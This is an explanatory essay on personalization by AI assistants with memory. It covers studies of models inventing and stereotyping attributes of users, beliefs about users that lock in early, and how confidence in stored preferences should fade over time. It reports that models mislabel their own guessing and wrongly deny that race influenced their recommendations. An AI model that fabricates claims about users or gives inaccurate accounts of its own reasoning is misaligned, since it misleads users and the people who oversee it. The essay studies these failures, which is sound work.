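| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |

Each model went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of its claims, and the average was 41.6%. Only about a quarter of the claims restated what the person had said. Fabrications, which had no group association behind them, outnumbered stereotypes three to one. Progress looks slow. The rate was 45.1% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 37.6% for GPT-5.4 nano, a small one from 2026.

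The rate depends heavily on the task, however:

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of home | 57.8 | 38.0 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2 | 40.4 | 7.8 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| Main source of stress | 39.8 | 30.7 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 22.0 |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7 | 28.5 | 10.2 | 35.3 | 26.0 |
| Dating profile | 28.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
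| Birthday gift | 27.0 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 32.9 | 40.0 |

Some of these tasks practically require invention. In the first, the user asks the model to describe what it *thinks* their home looks like, so they want a guess. The instructions for every task also called for specific, personalized responses. The scoring is strict as well. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that she is planning a weekend trip counts as fabricated because the three facts don't mention one. Sun and colleagues defend this rule but acknowledge that it makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks. The average of about 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants invent things about people in everyday use.

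The 27% for gifts is harder to excuse, since a model could have suggested a chalk bag for a climber and left it at that. In the letters of recommendation, models credited people with exceptional leadership and with mentoring junior colleagues because such claims are common in them. The user asked for a convincing letter, but an employer would read those claims as true.

### People who defy expectations

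Fifty of the 150 people fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another fifty defy them. Derek Park, for example, teaches kindergarten, has just knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and can deadlift 500 pounds. The remaining fifty are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for people who fit a stereotype, 43.9% for neutral people and 37.0% for those who defied a stereotype. All twelve models had a lower rate for people who defied stereotypes than for people who fit them.

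The models did better with the people they should find hardest to predict. Stereotypes fell from 12.7% of claims to 7.6%, and fabrications from 32.1% to 29.4%. The difference must come from the three facts, because the models never saw the full profiles and the judge based its labels only on those facts. An unusual combination like Derek's probably gives a model more specific material and makes a stock description harder to apply. These rates ignore accuracy, so they don't show that the claims about Derek were more often true. The stereotypes that remained were more likely to be wrong about him than about the nurse.

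### Asking a model about its own guesses

In this experiment, a company that chose the model with the lowest self-reported rate of guessing would have picked the worst one. Qwen3-8B classified only 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classified 48.7% of them that way, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 classified the largest share of its own claims as over-inference but was near the middle in the judge's ratings. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the order was exactly reversed. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others, and that the strict ones may also be more cautious when they write.

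Twelve models are too few to be sure that the order runs backwards. The 95% interval for the correlation extends from −0.90 to 0.06, and the published figures give only −0.33 when GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B are excluded. A company comparing models needs an outside check either way, because even a correlation of zero would make the models' own reports useless for comparison.

Reports from a single model are more useful. Sun and colleagues tested how well these reports separated the half of a model's responses with more over-inference from the half with less, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, and most were above 0.75. The tasks may partly explain these scores, since a model that flagged every description of a home would also beat chance.

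Models also seem more careful when inference is the explicit task. When models were asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and explain why, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences wrong. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, because a claim can be unsupported without being wrong. But they suggest that models can often identify what the evidence supports and don't apply that ability when writing a dating profile.

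### Eight rounds of notes

The guesses described so far appeared in finished text, which a user can read and reject. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the same models keep notes on two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 had an average of 18.5 inferred attributes per person after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Nine of the twelve models added attributes at a nearly constant rate, between about 5 and 15 per round. The five fastest removed at most 5% of their attributes from one round to the next. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B replaced most of their notes each round, so their totals grew little or not at all.

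The growth in entries is weak evidence of the models' own tendencies, because they had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Even with that exception, the researchers saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". This may not be a contradiction, since the person could have visited cities for work before. A larger test without the instruction to keep entries would show how much of the growth comes from the models themselves. In a real product, a mistaken note kept this way also affects the answers that might otherwise have revealed the mistake.

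### Why notes look better than finished answers

ChatGPT's memories can be 84% grounded even though models over-infer in about 42% of their claims, because the first figure covers notes that an assistant chose to save and the second covers text that it had to write on request. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved something after only about one message in eleven, so it could wait until a user said something clear. A model asked to write a letter of recommendation from three facts can't wait for more information.

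The two studies also measure different things, since the 84% is a share of words and the 42% is a share of claims. The closest match to the 42% is the 9% of ChatGPT's entries that GPT-4o rated as weakly supported or unsupported. That is still far lower, partly because GPT-4o could draw on a user's whole history instead of three sentences.

An assistant with accurate notes can therefore still give inaccurate answers. ChatGPT could correctly save that Alex is a software engineer who climbs, and a model that reads this note could still describe Alex's apartment as minimalist. An error in an answer can also end up in the notes, as it did with the friend named Mark. If a memory system reads past chats without separating the user's words from the assistant's, a leadership award the assistant invented for a letter in May could be part of the user model in June.

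### Guessing who the user is

Some over-inference starts with a guess about the group a user belongs to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, then used probes to read what three small open models from 2024 had inferred about the users. When the topics were stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

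Users would have had trouble discovering these guesses by asking, because the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to direct questions about the user's race, gender or age. The guesses showed up in responses to indirect requests. After such a conversation, Llama responded to a request for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture" by writing about Korean street food and K-pop.

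Telling the model the user's gender helped, but not always. When simulated users stated their gender at the start and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe for Llama assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by pushing the model's internal activity toward the stated gender. For users who had stated nothing, pushing the activity toward "no information" made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.

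Such guesses can affect important advice. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighborhood recommendations. The users stated their race, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect. The recommendations shifted toward places with more people of the stated or implied race. The shift was large when users stated their race, smaller when they only mentioned something associated with it, and slight when they only wrote in a dialect.

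The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, and the models often wrongly said no. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied this influence to Black users, the neighborhoods it had recommended were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when a request gave no clue to the user's race. Asking these models was therefore not a reliable way to find out whether race had influenced them, though they are old and newer ones may behave differently.

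### Whether group statistics are fair evidence

The argument for using group statistics is that Bayes' rule needs a prior, and before a user has said much, the prior can only come from other people. Bakshi and colleagues used such a prior when they adjusted a client's stated attitude to risk toward what her age and income would predict. Sun and colleagues accept that such priors aren't unreasonable. They also point out that most personalization goes beyond what users have said, so an assistant that stopped inferring could personalize very little.

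An assistant with no information about a user's group still starts from a prior, and that prior suits some people better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when requests contained no clue to race, the recommendations were close to those for users who said they were White. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get results that fit them equally well.

One objection to recording guesses as facts is that some of them will be wrong. Suppose 70% of software engineers have modern apartments. An assistant that says Alex, a software engineer, has one runs a 30% risk of being wrong. If it makes five independent guesses, each 70% likely to be right, all five will be right only about 17% of the time.

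The assistant must also identify the user's group correctly. People of any background may like Mexican food, as Kantharuban and colleagues note, so a remark about food doesn't prove that a user belongs to a particular group. Suppose that 40% of a group wants a certain thing, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that the remark raises the chance that a user belongs to the group from 10% to 50%. If the remark has no other bearing on whether she wants the thing, the probability that she does should rise from 0.22 to 0.30. An assistant that treats the remark as proof of membership will raise it to 0.40, an increase of 0.18 instead of 0.08.

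Finally, a model's assumptions about a group can be wrong even when the user has said she belongs to it. For users who said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods that are home to 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered neighborhoods with more than half. Llama's selection might have matched a popular image of where Black people live.

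An assistant could answer all of these objections with better statistics. It would keep its prior as a probability, which evidence about the individual would soon outweigh. Sun and colleagues propose that memory systems label each item as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence, or generated without evidence. They didn't test this, but the labels would at least stop a guess about engineers from looking like something Alex had said.

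Unfairness is harder to fix because a correct statistic can still be unfair to use. Even a good prior is repeatedly wrong about the same people. Derek would get the same wrong guesses about kindergarten teachers from every new assistant, while a more typical teacher would rarely notice the guessing. In some decisions, accuracy isn't the main concern. Landlords and lenders in American cities long kept minorities out of many neighborhoods, and an assistant that steers people to neighborhoods by race would reinforce that segregation, even if most users liked its suggestions.

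Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should take a user's identity into account only when the user wants them to, and should be open about doing so. They admit that it is often hard to tell what the user wants. A student who says she is Black when asking about universities may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. Another who mentions volunteering for a group that serves Black neighborhoods may only be describing her experience.

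The same problem could arise with something as ordinary as answer length. Suppose Ana's assistant had guessed from her phrasing that she wasn't a native speaker, and suppose non-native speakers do prefer shorter answers on average. The assistant would have had a sound statistical reason to give her three sentences about the lease, but she would have missed the notice period because it had followed other people's preferences.

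## How first impressions become locked in

A belief about a user can last for months because evidence keeps supporting it, or because nothing ever tests it. *Lock-in* is the persistence of an early belief about a user that a correct reasoner would have revised or tested. Suppose an assistant has given Ana 200 short answers and she was content with most of them. If it has also given her 20 long answers and she usually asked for a shorter version, it has good reason to be confident that she prefers short answers. But if it has never given her a long answer, her reactions show only that she finds short ones acceptable.

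The two assistants may be equally confident, so a high probability isn't a sign of lock-in. It is more useful to ask whether the assistant would believe something different by now if Ana's preference were different. (A belief that was correct at first and went out of date when the user changed is a separate problem.)

A first impression can become locked in because the assistant gives early evidence too much weight, because it acts on its belief and so never sees contrary evidence, because summaries omit the belief's source and uncertainty, or because the user adapts to the assistant. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another. For example, weighing evidence correctly doesn't help if the assistant never sees the contrary evidence.

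### Order effects when people judge people

If a preference is fixed, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion, but people don't always follow this rule. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read two groups the same six adjectives describing a person, in opposite orders. Most of the 34 people who heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" described an able person with some shortcomings. Most of the 24 who heard the reverse order described a person whose problems got in the way of his abilities.

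Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that listeners interpreted the later words to fit it. Many people in the first group understood "impulsive" and "critical" in a favorable sense, while many in the second understood them in an unfavorable one. In another experiment, 52 people heard the first three adjectives as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then learned that both lists described the same person. Of these, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard all six adjectives together. The words were harder to reconcile once people had formed a separate impression from each half.

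Not everyone showed the effect. When 24 people heard both orders, 10 said their impression hadn't changed, and some of them had waited for the whole list before forming one. The results were also less clear for a list of mostly favorable words with "evasive" at one end. Some people who heard "evasive" last ignored it, while others said it had overturned everything before it.

Later studies support a small primacy effect for lists of words. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, found one across five experiments with 2,882 people. Sullivan told some participants that a computer had ordered the words at random, and found no evidence that the effect arises because listeners assume a speaker mentions the most important trait first. *Matters Order* (2019) found a strong effect on indirect measures of attitude in three experiments with nearly 900 people. FORRT's record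 of replications, *Forming impressions of personality*, lists one failure, but it concerns Asch's claim that warmth is especially important, not order.

The primacy effect may disappear when people watch behavior instead of hearing adjectives. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 people judged videos of 200 others in ten situations. Early situations had no extra influence on the overall impression, which was more closely related to judgments from later situations.

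An assistant's notes resemble Asch's lists more than those videos, because they are short descriptions without the behavior behind them. But language models may not read them as Asch's listeners did. In the letter-counting task described earlier, models that answered directly gave too much weight to the latest letters, not the first.

Asch's explanation suggests a different risk, that an assistant will interpret ambiguous evidence in light of an existing belief and then count the interpretation as new evidence. Suppose an assistant starts with a 60% probability that Ana prefers short answers, or odds of 1.5. She replies "OK" to a short answer. If she is equally likely to say this whether or not she prefers short answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 60%. But if the assistant treats "OK" as approval of the length and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability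 rises to 69%. After ten such replies, the odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86, and the probability is 99%, even though none of the replies was evidence of her preference.

### Models that answer too soon

Language models can commit to an early interpretation within a single conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing a program or solving a school math problem. In one version, the model received all the instructions in one message. In the other, a simulated user revealed them one at a time. For example, the user might first ask how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

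Laban and Hayashi found that models performed 39% worse on average when instructions came gradually. The models did almost as well as usual when they received the same pieces of the instructions together in one message, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a complete answer, and then kept relying on it even when new instructions contradicted it. Their answers also tended to grow longer with each attempt, which suggests they were adding to old answers instead of starting again.

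Models seemed to do better when they answered later in the conversation. On programming and math tasks, they scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Conversations in which a model answers early may differ in other ways, so these figures don't prove that waiting helps.

A second comparison is more convincing. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user repeated all the instructions in a final message, but 90.9 when it received them in its first message. The information was the same, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts, probably caused the difference. A real product could repeat every instruction so far at each turn, but this raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3.

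Models gave too much weight to the latest information as well as the earliest. When they summarized documents that arrived over eight turns, they cited those from the first and last turns more often than those from the middle.

More recent work disagrees about the cause but suggests that training can largely remove the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misread what users intend rather than lack the ability to do the tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model's behavior with complete instructions to train the same model to handle instructions that come gradually. Small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The paper, from May 2026, reports that even leading models still did worse when instructions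 came gradually.

If an assistant has no memory of past conversations, a user can escape a bad start by opening a new one. Persistent memory can carry the early interpretation over. For example, if the assistant decides within the first two messages that a user is in a hurry and saves this as a preference, the next conversation begins with the same assumption.

### How a reasonable choice hides the evidence

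An assistant can weigh all its evidence correctly and still get stuck, because its own choices determine what evidence it gets. Suppose that long answers satisfy Ana 70% of the time and short answers 60%, and that the assistant always finds out at once whether she was satisfied. It starts with a uniform prior for each style, meaning that it considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its estimate for a style is

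$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The assistant always uses the style with the higher estimate and keeps its current style if the estimates are equal. Both estimates start at 1/2, and the assistant happens to begin with a long answer.

This answer has a 30% chance of failing. If it does, the estimate for long answers falls to 1/3, and the assistant switches to short ones. It will go back only if the estimate for short answers falls below 1/3, which requires $f \ge 2s + 2$. Two failures at the start would be enough, but each success raises the number of failures needed by two.

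To find the probability of a return, imagine a score that goes up by 1 with each failure of a short answer and down by 2 with each success. The assistant returns to long answers if the score ever reaches 2. Let $r$ be the probability that the score ever rises by 1 from wherever it is now. Either the next answer fails, which has a probability of 0.4, or it succeeds and the score then has to rise by 3:

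$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^3$$

The solution below 1 is $r \approx 0.457$. The score has to rise by 1 twice before the assistant gives Ana another long answer, so the probability that this ever happens is $r^2$, or about 0.21. The probability that she never gets another long answer is therefore about 0.79.

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.79 gives about 0.24, so about 24 out of 100 users like Ana get the worse style from the second answer onward and never leave it. About three more get stuck after one long answer that succeeds and two that fail, and others get stuck later. Each of these users gets about ten more unsatisfactory answers per hundred than they would with the better style.

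More data doesn't help the stuck users, because all of it comes from short answers. The assistant's estimate for short answers approaches the true figure of 60%, while its estimate for long answers stays at 33%, based on one attempt. The full probability distribution would still give long answers a 16% chance of being better, but the assistant uses only the estimates, so it never tries long answers again to find out.

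Theorists call a program *greedy* if it always picks the option with the best current estimate. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy choice fails in problems of this kind. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) adds that a greedy program has a substantial chance of failing even if it starts with many trials of each option, and that the result also covers programs that use Bayes' rule. Trying a few long and short answers at the start would therefore reduce the risk for Ana but wouldn't remove it.

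Language models may not explore enough without help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a tendency to keep choosing options with known rewards, although some prompts made stronger models explore more. These results are from older models and simple games, so they are weak evidence about assistants in late 2026.

### Why even a far-sighted seller may stop testing

A greedy assistant considers only the next answer. An assistant that also values what it could learn for later isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem either. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a seller who can choose among a few prices and doesn't know how demand depends on them. Each price brings in money and also provides evidence about demand. Even a seller who balances the two optimally may settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake.

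First impressions become locked in because testing them risks a worse answer now, while the benefits come later and count for less. Ana's stuck assistant estimates that another long answer has a 33% chance of success, compared with about 60% for a short one. Even if it could learn the true success rate of long answers without testing them, it could expect only about two more satisfactory answers per hundred. Testing is worthwhile only if Ana is going to ask many more questions.

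*Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) explains why this may not reassure the seller. An optimal policy does best on average over all the markets the seller might have faced, but the seller faces only one. Similarly, it doesn't help Ana that the policy works well for people in general.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) give a stronger result in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, the newest paper in this line. They consider a seller who can choose any price in a range and knows that demand follows a straight line, but not which one. Suppose the seller would sell $120 - x$ items at a price of $x$, but believes the number is $160 - 2x$. Under this belief the best price is 40, at which the seller expects to sell 80 items. The seller does sell 80 at that price, so sales give no sign that the belief is wrong. Revenue is 3,200, but it would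 be 3,600 at a price of 60.

The seller could discover the error only by trying other prices. In this model, the precision of what the seller knows about the slope grows with each sale by roughly

$$(x_{t+1} - \bar{x}_t)^2$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new price and $\bar{x}_t$ is the average of earlier ones. As the seller settles on a price, the difference shrinks towards zero and learning stops. The same would happen if an assistant learned about length from answers that were all around 60 words.

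Kaji and colleagues prove that a seller with a confident belief near such a mistake can remain near it with probability close to 1, even when experimenting optimally. Under some technical conditions, any seller who values the present more than the future has zero probability of ever learning the true line. The seller can know this in advance and still be right to follow the optimal policy.

Failing to learn the truth counts as lock-in, as defined here, only when a test would have been worthwhile. Sometimes a correct reasoner would also have stopped testing. Ana asks hundreds of questions, so testing how long she likes everyday answers to be would probably be worthwhile, but testing how she likes her lease explained might never bring enough benefit to justify the test.

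The proof also assumes that the seller gets no outside evidence. An assistant often gets such evidence because users can ask for more detail, though Ana had no reason to ask in July.

### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because users can mostly click only on what the software shows them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. Each user picked items partly by taste and partly by where the items appeared in the list. It compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on behavior that their earlier suggestions had influenced.

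One study measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than perfect recommendations would have, without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally overlapped more with the user most similar to them.

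In this simulation, users' tastes stayed fixed, but the software changed what they did and then treated their behavior as evidence of what they liked. An assistant would do much the same if it gave Ana only short answers and recorded each time that she had accepted one.

### Notes that have lost their source

Summaries can lock in a belief even if contrary evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant's first note on Ana is *probably prefers short answers (60%), based on one week in March*. A later summary shortens this to *seems to prefer short answers*, and the next one to *prefers short answers*. A model that reads the last version may treat the claim as nearly certain, even though nobody has added any evidence.

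The lost doubt makes the belief harder to correct. Suppose Ana is three times as likely to ask for a fuller explanation if she doesn't prefer short answers as if she does. If the probability that she prefers short answers starts at 60%, one such request lowers it to 33%. If the software treats the note as 99% certain, it takes five independent requests to bring the probability below 50%.

When a note doesn't preserve its source, the software can no longer reconsider the evidence behind it. Suppose Ana mentions in August that she was up against a deadline in March. If the note lists the dates of her requests for short answers, the software can identify them as coming from one hurried week and give them much less weight. But nothing connects her preference to that deadline if the note records only that she prefers short answers.

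*Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou et al., 2026) proposes a design that would keep this connection. Each record includes its source, when the event happened, and when the software could first use the record. Ana's deadline was in March, but the software didn't receive that information until August. With both dates recorded, the software could correct its record of March while preserving what information it had then. The design also keeps a user's statements separate from the model's interpretations.

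Hou and colleagues point out a related danger in deciding whom a record is about. Suppose Ana shares an account with a colleague who writes curt messages. If the software attributes these messages to Ana because it already believes she is impatient, and then treats them as evidence that she is, the belief reinforces itself. Recording why it attributed the messages to her would let the software undo the mistake. The proposal is a framework without experiments, so it is not yet known how much such records would help in practice.

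### Users who adapt to the assistant

A user may also change her behavior until it fits the assistant's belief about her. If the assistant always answers briefly, Ana may learn to ask it only narrow questions and take larger ones to a lawyer or another assistant. Her later conversations then accurately show that short answers work for the questions she asks, but the assistant's brevity has affected which questions she brings to it.

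Ana may also come to like short answers. The belief that she likes them has then become true, and a correct reasoner wouldn't reject it. How it became true may still matter, especially if she would have been better off keeping her earlier habits. The pages of notes don't distinguish a preference Ana had before using the assistant from one she developed while using it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study when recommendations push a user's interests to extremes. In the simplest version, each time the software shows an item, the user's interest $\mu$ in it changes according to

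$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

where $b$ is a constant push in one direction and $k$ determines whether interest feeds on itself. Suppose $b$ is 0 and interest starts at 1. If $k$ is 0.1, interest reaches 6.7 after 20 showings. If $k$ is −0.1, perhaps because the user gets bored, it falls to 0.12. The same recommender could therefore produce a runaway loop with one user and none with another.

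The researchers then simulated a user whose interest in an item tended to rise after a click and fall without one. The software chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Its recommendations and the user's strongest interests both quickly narrowed to about five items, except when it chose at random. A version that knew the user's current interests exactly changed them faster than two versions that had to explore to learn them, so a more accurate user model can make this kind of loop worse.

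A large amount of random variation slowed the loop, but a small amount sped it up by helping the program find the items that reinforced themselves fastest. So exploration can correct a wrong belief about a user's tastes when they are fixed, but when tastes can change, it can also help software discover how to change them.

The simulation doesn't show how common such loops are, since the researchers built it so that interests would always become extreme. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Among the studies that Jiang and colleagues review, one found that users of the film site MovieLens received and watched a narrower range of films over time. But a 2015 study of Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Another study linked online services to greater political polarization but also to more exposure to the side readers liked less. Three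 studies of online news from 2016 to 2018 found evidence against the feared effects.

Most of this counter-evidence concerns news, which people get from many sources. Ana's assistant may be the only source that explains a lease to her, so the weak feedback loops found in news don't show that hers would be weak.

### Occasional variation

The most direct way to get the missing evidence is to try the other style sometimes. Suppose Ana's assistant uses the style it considers worse in one answer out of ten. If it has correctly settled on long answers, the share of answers that satisfy her falls from 70% to 69%. If it is stuck on short answers, it starts to collect evidence about long ones. There is a 34% chance that the next three long answers all succeed, which would raise its estimate of their success rate from 33% to 67%. With average luck, switching to long answers takes about nine trials,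 or 90 conversations.

Over a long period, varying the answers benefits users as a group. Without variation, the 24 stuck users each lose ten satisfactory answers per hundred, an average of 2.4 across all 100 users. With constant variation, every user loses about one per hundred. Drawing at random from the assistant's beliefs, as in the Spotify simulation, works better still because the assistant tests less as it becomes more certain. With this method, the stuck assistant would at first try a long answer in about one in six conversations.

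The user suffers when a test goes badly, and this may happen at a bad moment. In March, Ana would have had to read 600 words an hour before her deadline. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) notes that exploration is difficult when software interacts with people, and that it takes more engineering work than using the current best estimate. Some tests are also much riskier than others. An unnecessarily long answer about a lease wastes two minutes, whereas an unnecessarily short one could cost three months' rent.

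An assistant can often reduce this drawback by giving a short answer with further detail below it. If Ana asks about the detail, the assistant has some evidence that she wants it, without having withheld either version. If she doesn't mention it, the evidence about her preference is weaker, because she may not have noticed it. The assistant could also avoid the experiment by asking which she prefers, but that would interrupt her.

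### Kept sources and expiry dates

Keeping a record of where a belief came from helps when the software has misinterpreted the evidence or started treating a tentative belief as certain. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record what their software was recommending along with how people responded. For Ana, the note might read *accepted 14 short answers, received no long ones*. This shows that evidence about long answers is missing, but the assistant still has to try one or ask Ana to get it.

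The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A note that Ana asked for short answers during a deadline reveals little, but a note that a user asked for simpler explanations in the week of a cancer diagnosis reveals much more than *prefers simple explanations*. A user who deletes that conversation probably wants the diagnosis removed from the note too. The software would then have to keep the claim without its evidence or delete both, and deleting both is safer if the evidence was weak. Longer notes also take up more of what the model can read at once, and they may not correct a first impression. GPT-4o's trouble with repeated instructions shows that a model can have all the evidence available and still follow its earlier interpretation.

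An expiry date removes a note unless new evidence renews it. If *Ana prefers short answers* had expired after a month, it wouldn't have affected her question in July. But a user who really does prefer short answers would have to say so every month, which defeats much of the purpose of memory. Expiry suits plans and passing states better than lasting preferences, and letting a note about an allergy expire could be dangerous.

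Expiry also does little for an assistant that is stuck because of its own choices. If only the record of the failed long answer expires, the estimate for long answers returns to 50%, which is still below the 60% estimate for short answers, so the assistant doesn't try a long one. If both records expire, both estimates return to 50%, and the assistant has a two-in-three chance of trying a long answer at some point. But this also resets the estimates for users who were correctly getting long answers, and at least 24 in 100 of them would then get stuck with short ones.

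## Telling a changed preference from noise

With an expiry date, a note counts as fully valid until a certain day and worthless afterwards. It would be more accurate to lower confidence in the note gradually, at a rate that depends on how often people's preferences change. Suppose Ana has asked for short answers over a whole year, rather than in one hurried week, and then asks for a detailed answer in October. She may now want more detail in general, or this may be one unusual request. A *preference change* is a real shift in what the user wants, rather than random variation in how they express it.

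An assistant that updates its beliefs about a user slowly will keep acting on old preferences after they have changed, but updating quickly makes it treat passing moods as new preferences. No update speed avoids both errors, because the first unusual request looks the same whether the user's preference has changed or the mood will pass.

Both errors occur in practice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports the hasty error in the language model GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved a note about brevity in 45% of test episodes where the user had only asked for a two-line summary. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the slow error. Illingworth had told a research tool to bring only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful work in the field then began to appear as preprints and reports from AI companies, and for months the tool left it out. The error was hard to notice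 because its only symptom was missing papers.

### Confidence that fades in silence

The simplest model of change has two states: Ana either prefers short answers or doesn't. The *change rate* $c$ is the probability that a given preference changes within a given period, here a month. If the assistant assigns a probability of $p$ to her preferring short answers and then gets no evidence for a month, the probability becomes

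$$p' = (1-c)\,p + c\,(1-p)$$

The first term covers the case where she had the preference and kept it, and the second the case where she lacked it and acquired it. After $n$ silent months, a belief that started at $p_0$ has moved to

$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-2c)^n$$

If Ana's preference has a 2% chance of changing each month, a belief about it held at 0.90 falls to 0.81 after six months, even with no evidence against it, because her preference may have changed in that time.

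This small loss of confidence matters once evidence arrives. Suppose she is five times as likely to ask for detail if she doesn't prefer short answers as if she does. By Bayes' rule, her request lowers the probability that she prefers short answers from 0.81 to 0.47. Without the decay, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.64, and the assistant would still think she probably prefers them. A second request for detail a month later, about something unrelated, would lower the probability from 0.47 to 0.15. If the second request came the next morning and was about the same subject, it would lower the probability much less, since both requests probably have the same cause.

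If an assistant assumes that people gain and lose a preference at the same rate, its belief will drift to 50% without new evidence. This is wrong if one of the two states is more common. If people lose a preference for short answers at a rate of 2% a month and gain one at 1%, the probability should settle at one third, which is the share of people who would have the preference in the long run. So an old belief should fade towards what the assistant would assume about a stranger. Rates also differ between claims. A food allergy rarely goes away, so the assistant should be almost as confident about it after a year without new evidence.

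A program could apply the formula whenever it loads a note, but the note would need a date and a probability, and *Ana prefers short answers* has neither. Many memory systems give older notes less weight, but *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that new observations trigger their updates, a limitation it calls trigger blindness. If Ana doesn't mention answer length for six months, nothing prompts such a system to recheck the note.

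### Too slow or too fast

A calculation shows how much the assumed rate of preference change matters. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that Ana prefers short answers and gets one independent signal a month about her preference. Each signal is right five times out of six, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Every signal favors short answers for two years, and then contrary signals begin to arrive.

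| Assumed change rate | Probability after two years | Contrary months in a row before it falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a month | Practically 100% | 25 |
| 2% a month | 99.5% | 3 |
| 20% a month | 94% | 1 |

An assistant that assumes people never change needs as much evidence to abandon a belief as it gathered in favor of it, so it would keep acting on Ana's old preference for two more years. An assistant that assumes a 20% chance of change would revise its belief after a single contrary signal. But one signal in six is wrong even if Ana hasn't changed, so it would misjudge her in about two months of every year. An assistant that assumes a 2% chance notices a real change within a few months and wrongly concludes that she has changed only about once in ten years.

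The compromise works this well because the signals are strong and independent. If they were right only 60% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), the assistant that assumes 2% would need six contrary months in a row. Even after a real change, Ana would rarely produce such a run, because four in ten of her signals would still be wrong. With evidence that weak, no assumed change rate would let an assistant both notice real changes quickly and ignore noise.

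### How often people change

Few studies have measured how often everyday preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks. In seven surveys, participants rated 52 preferences, such as for new foods or detailed planning, on a seven-point scale. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated those six again at the next survey.

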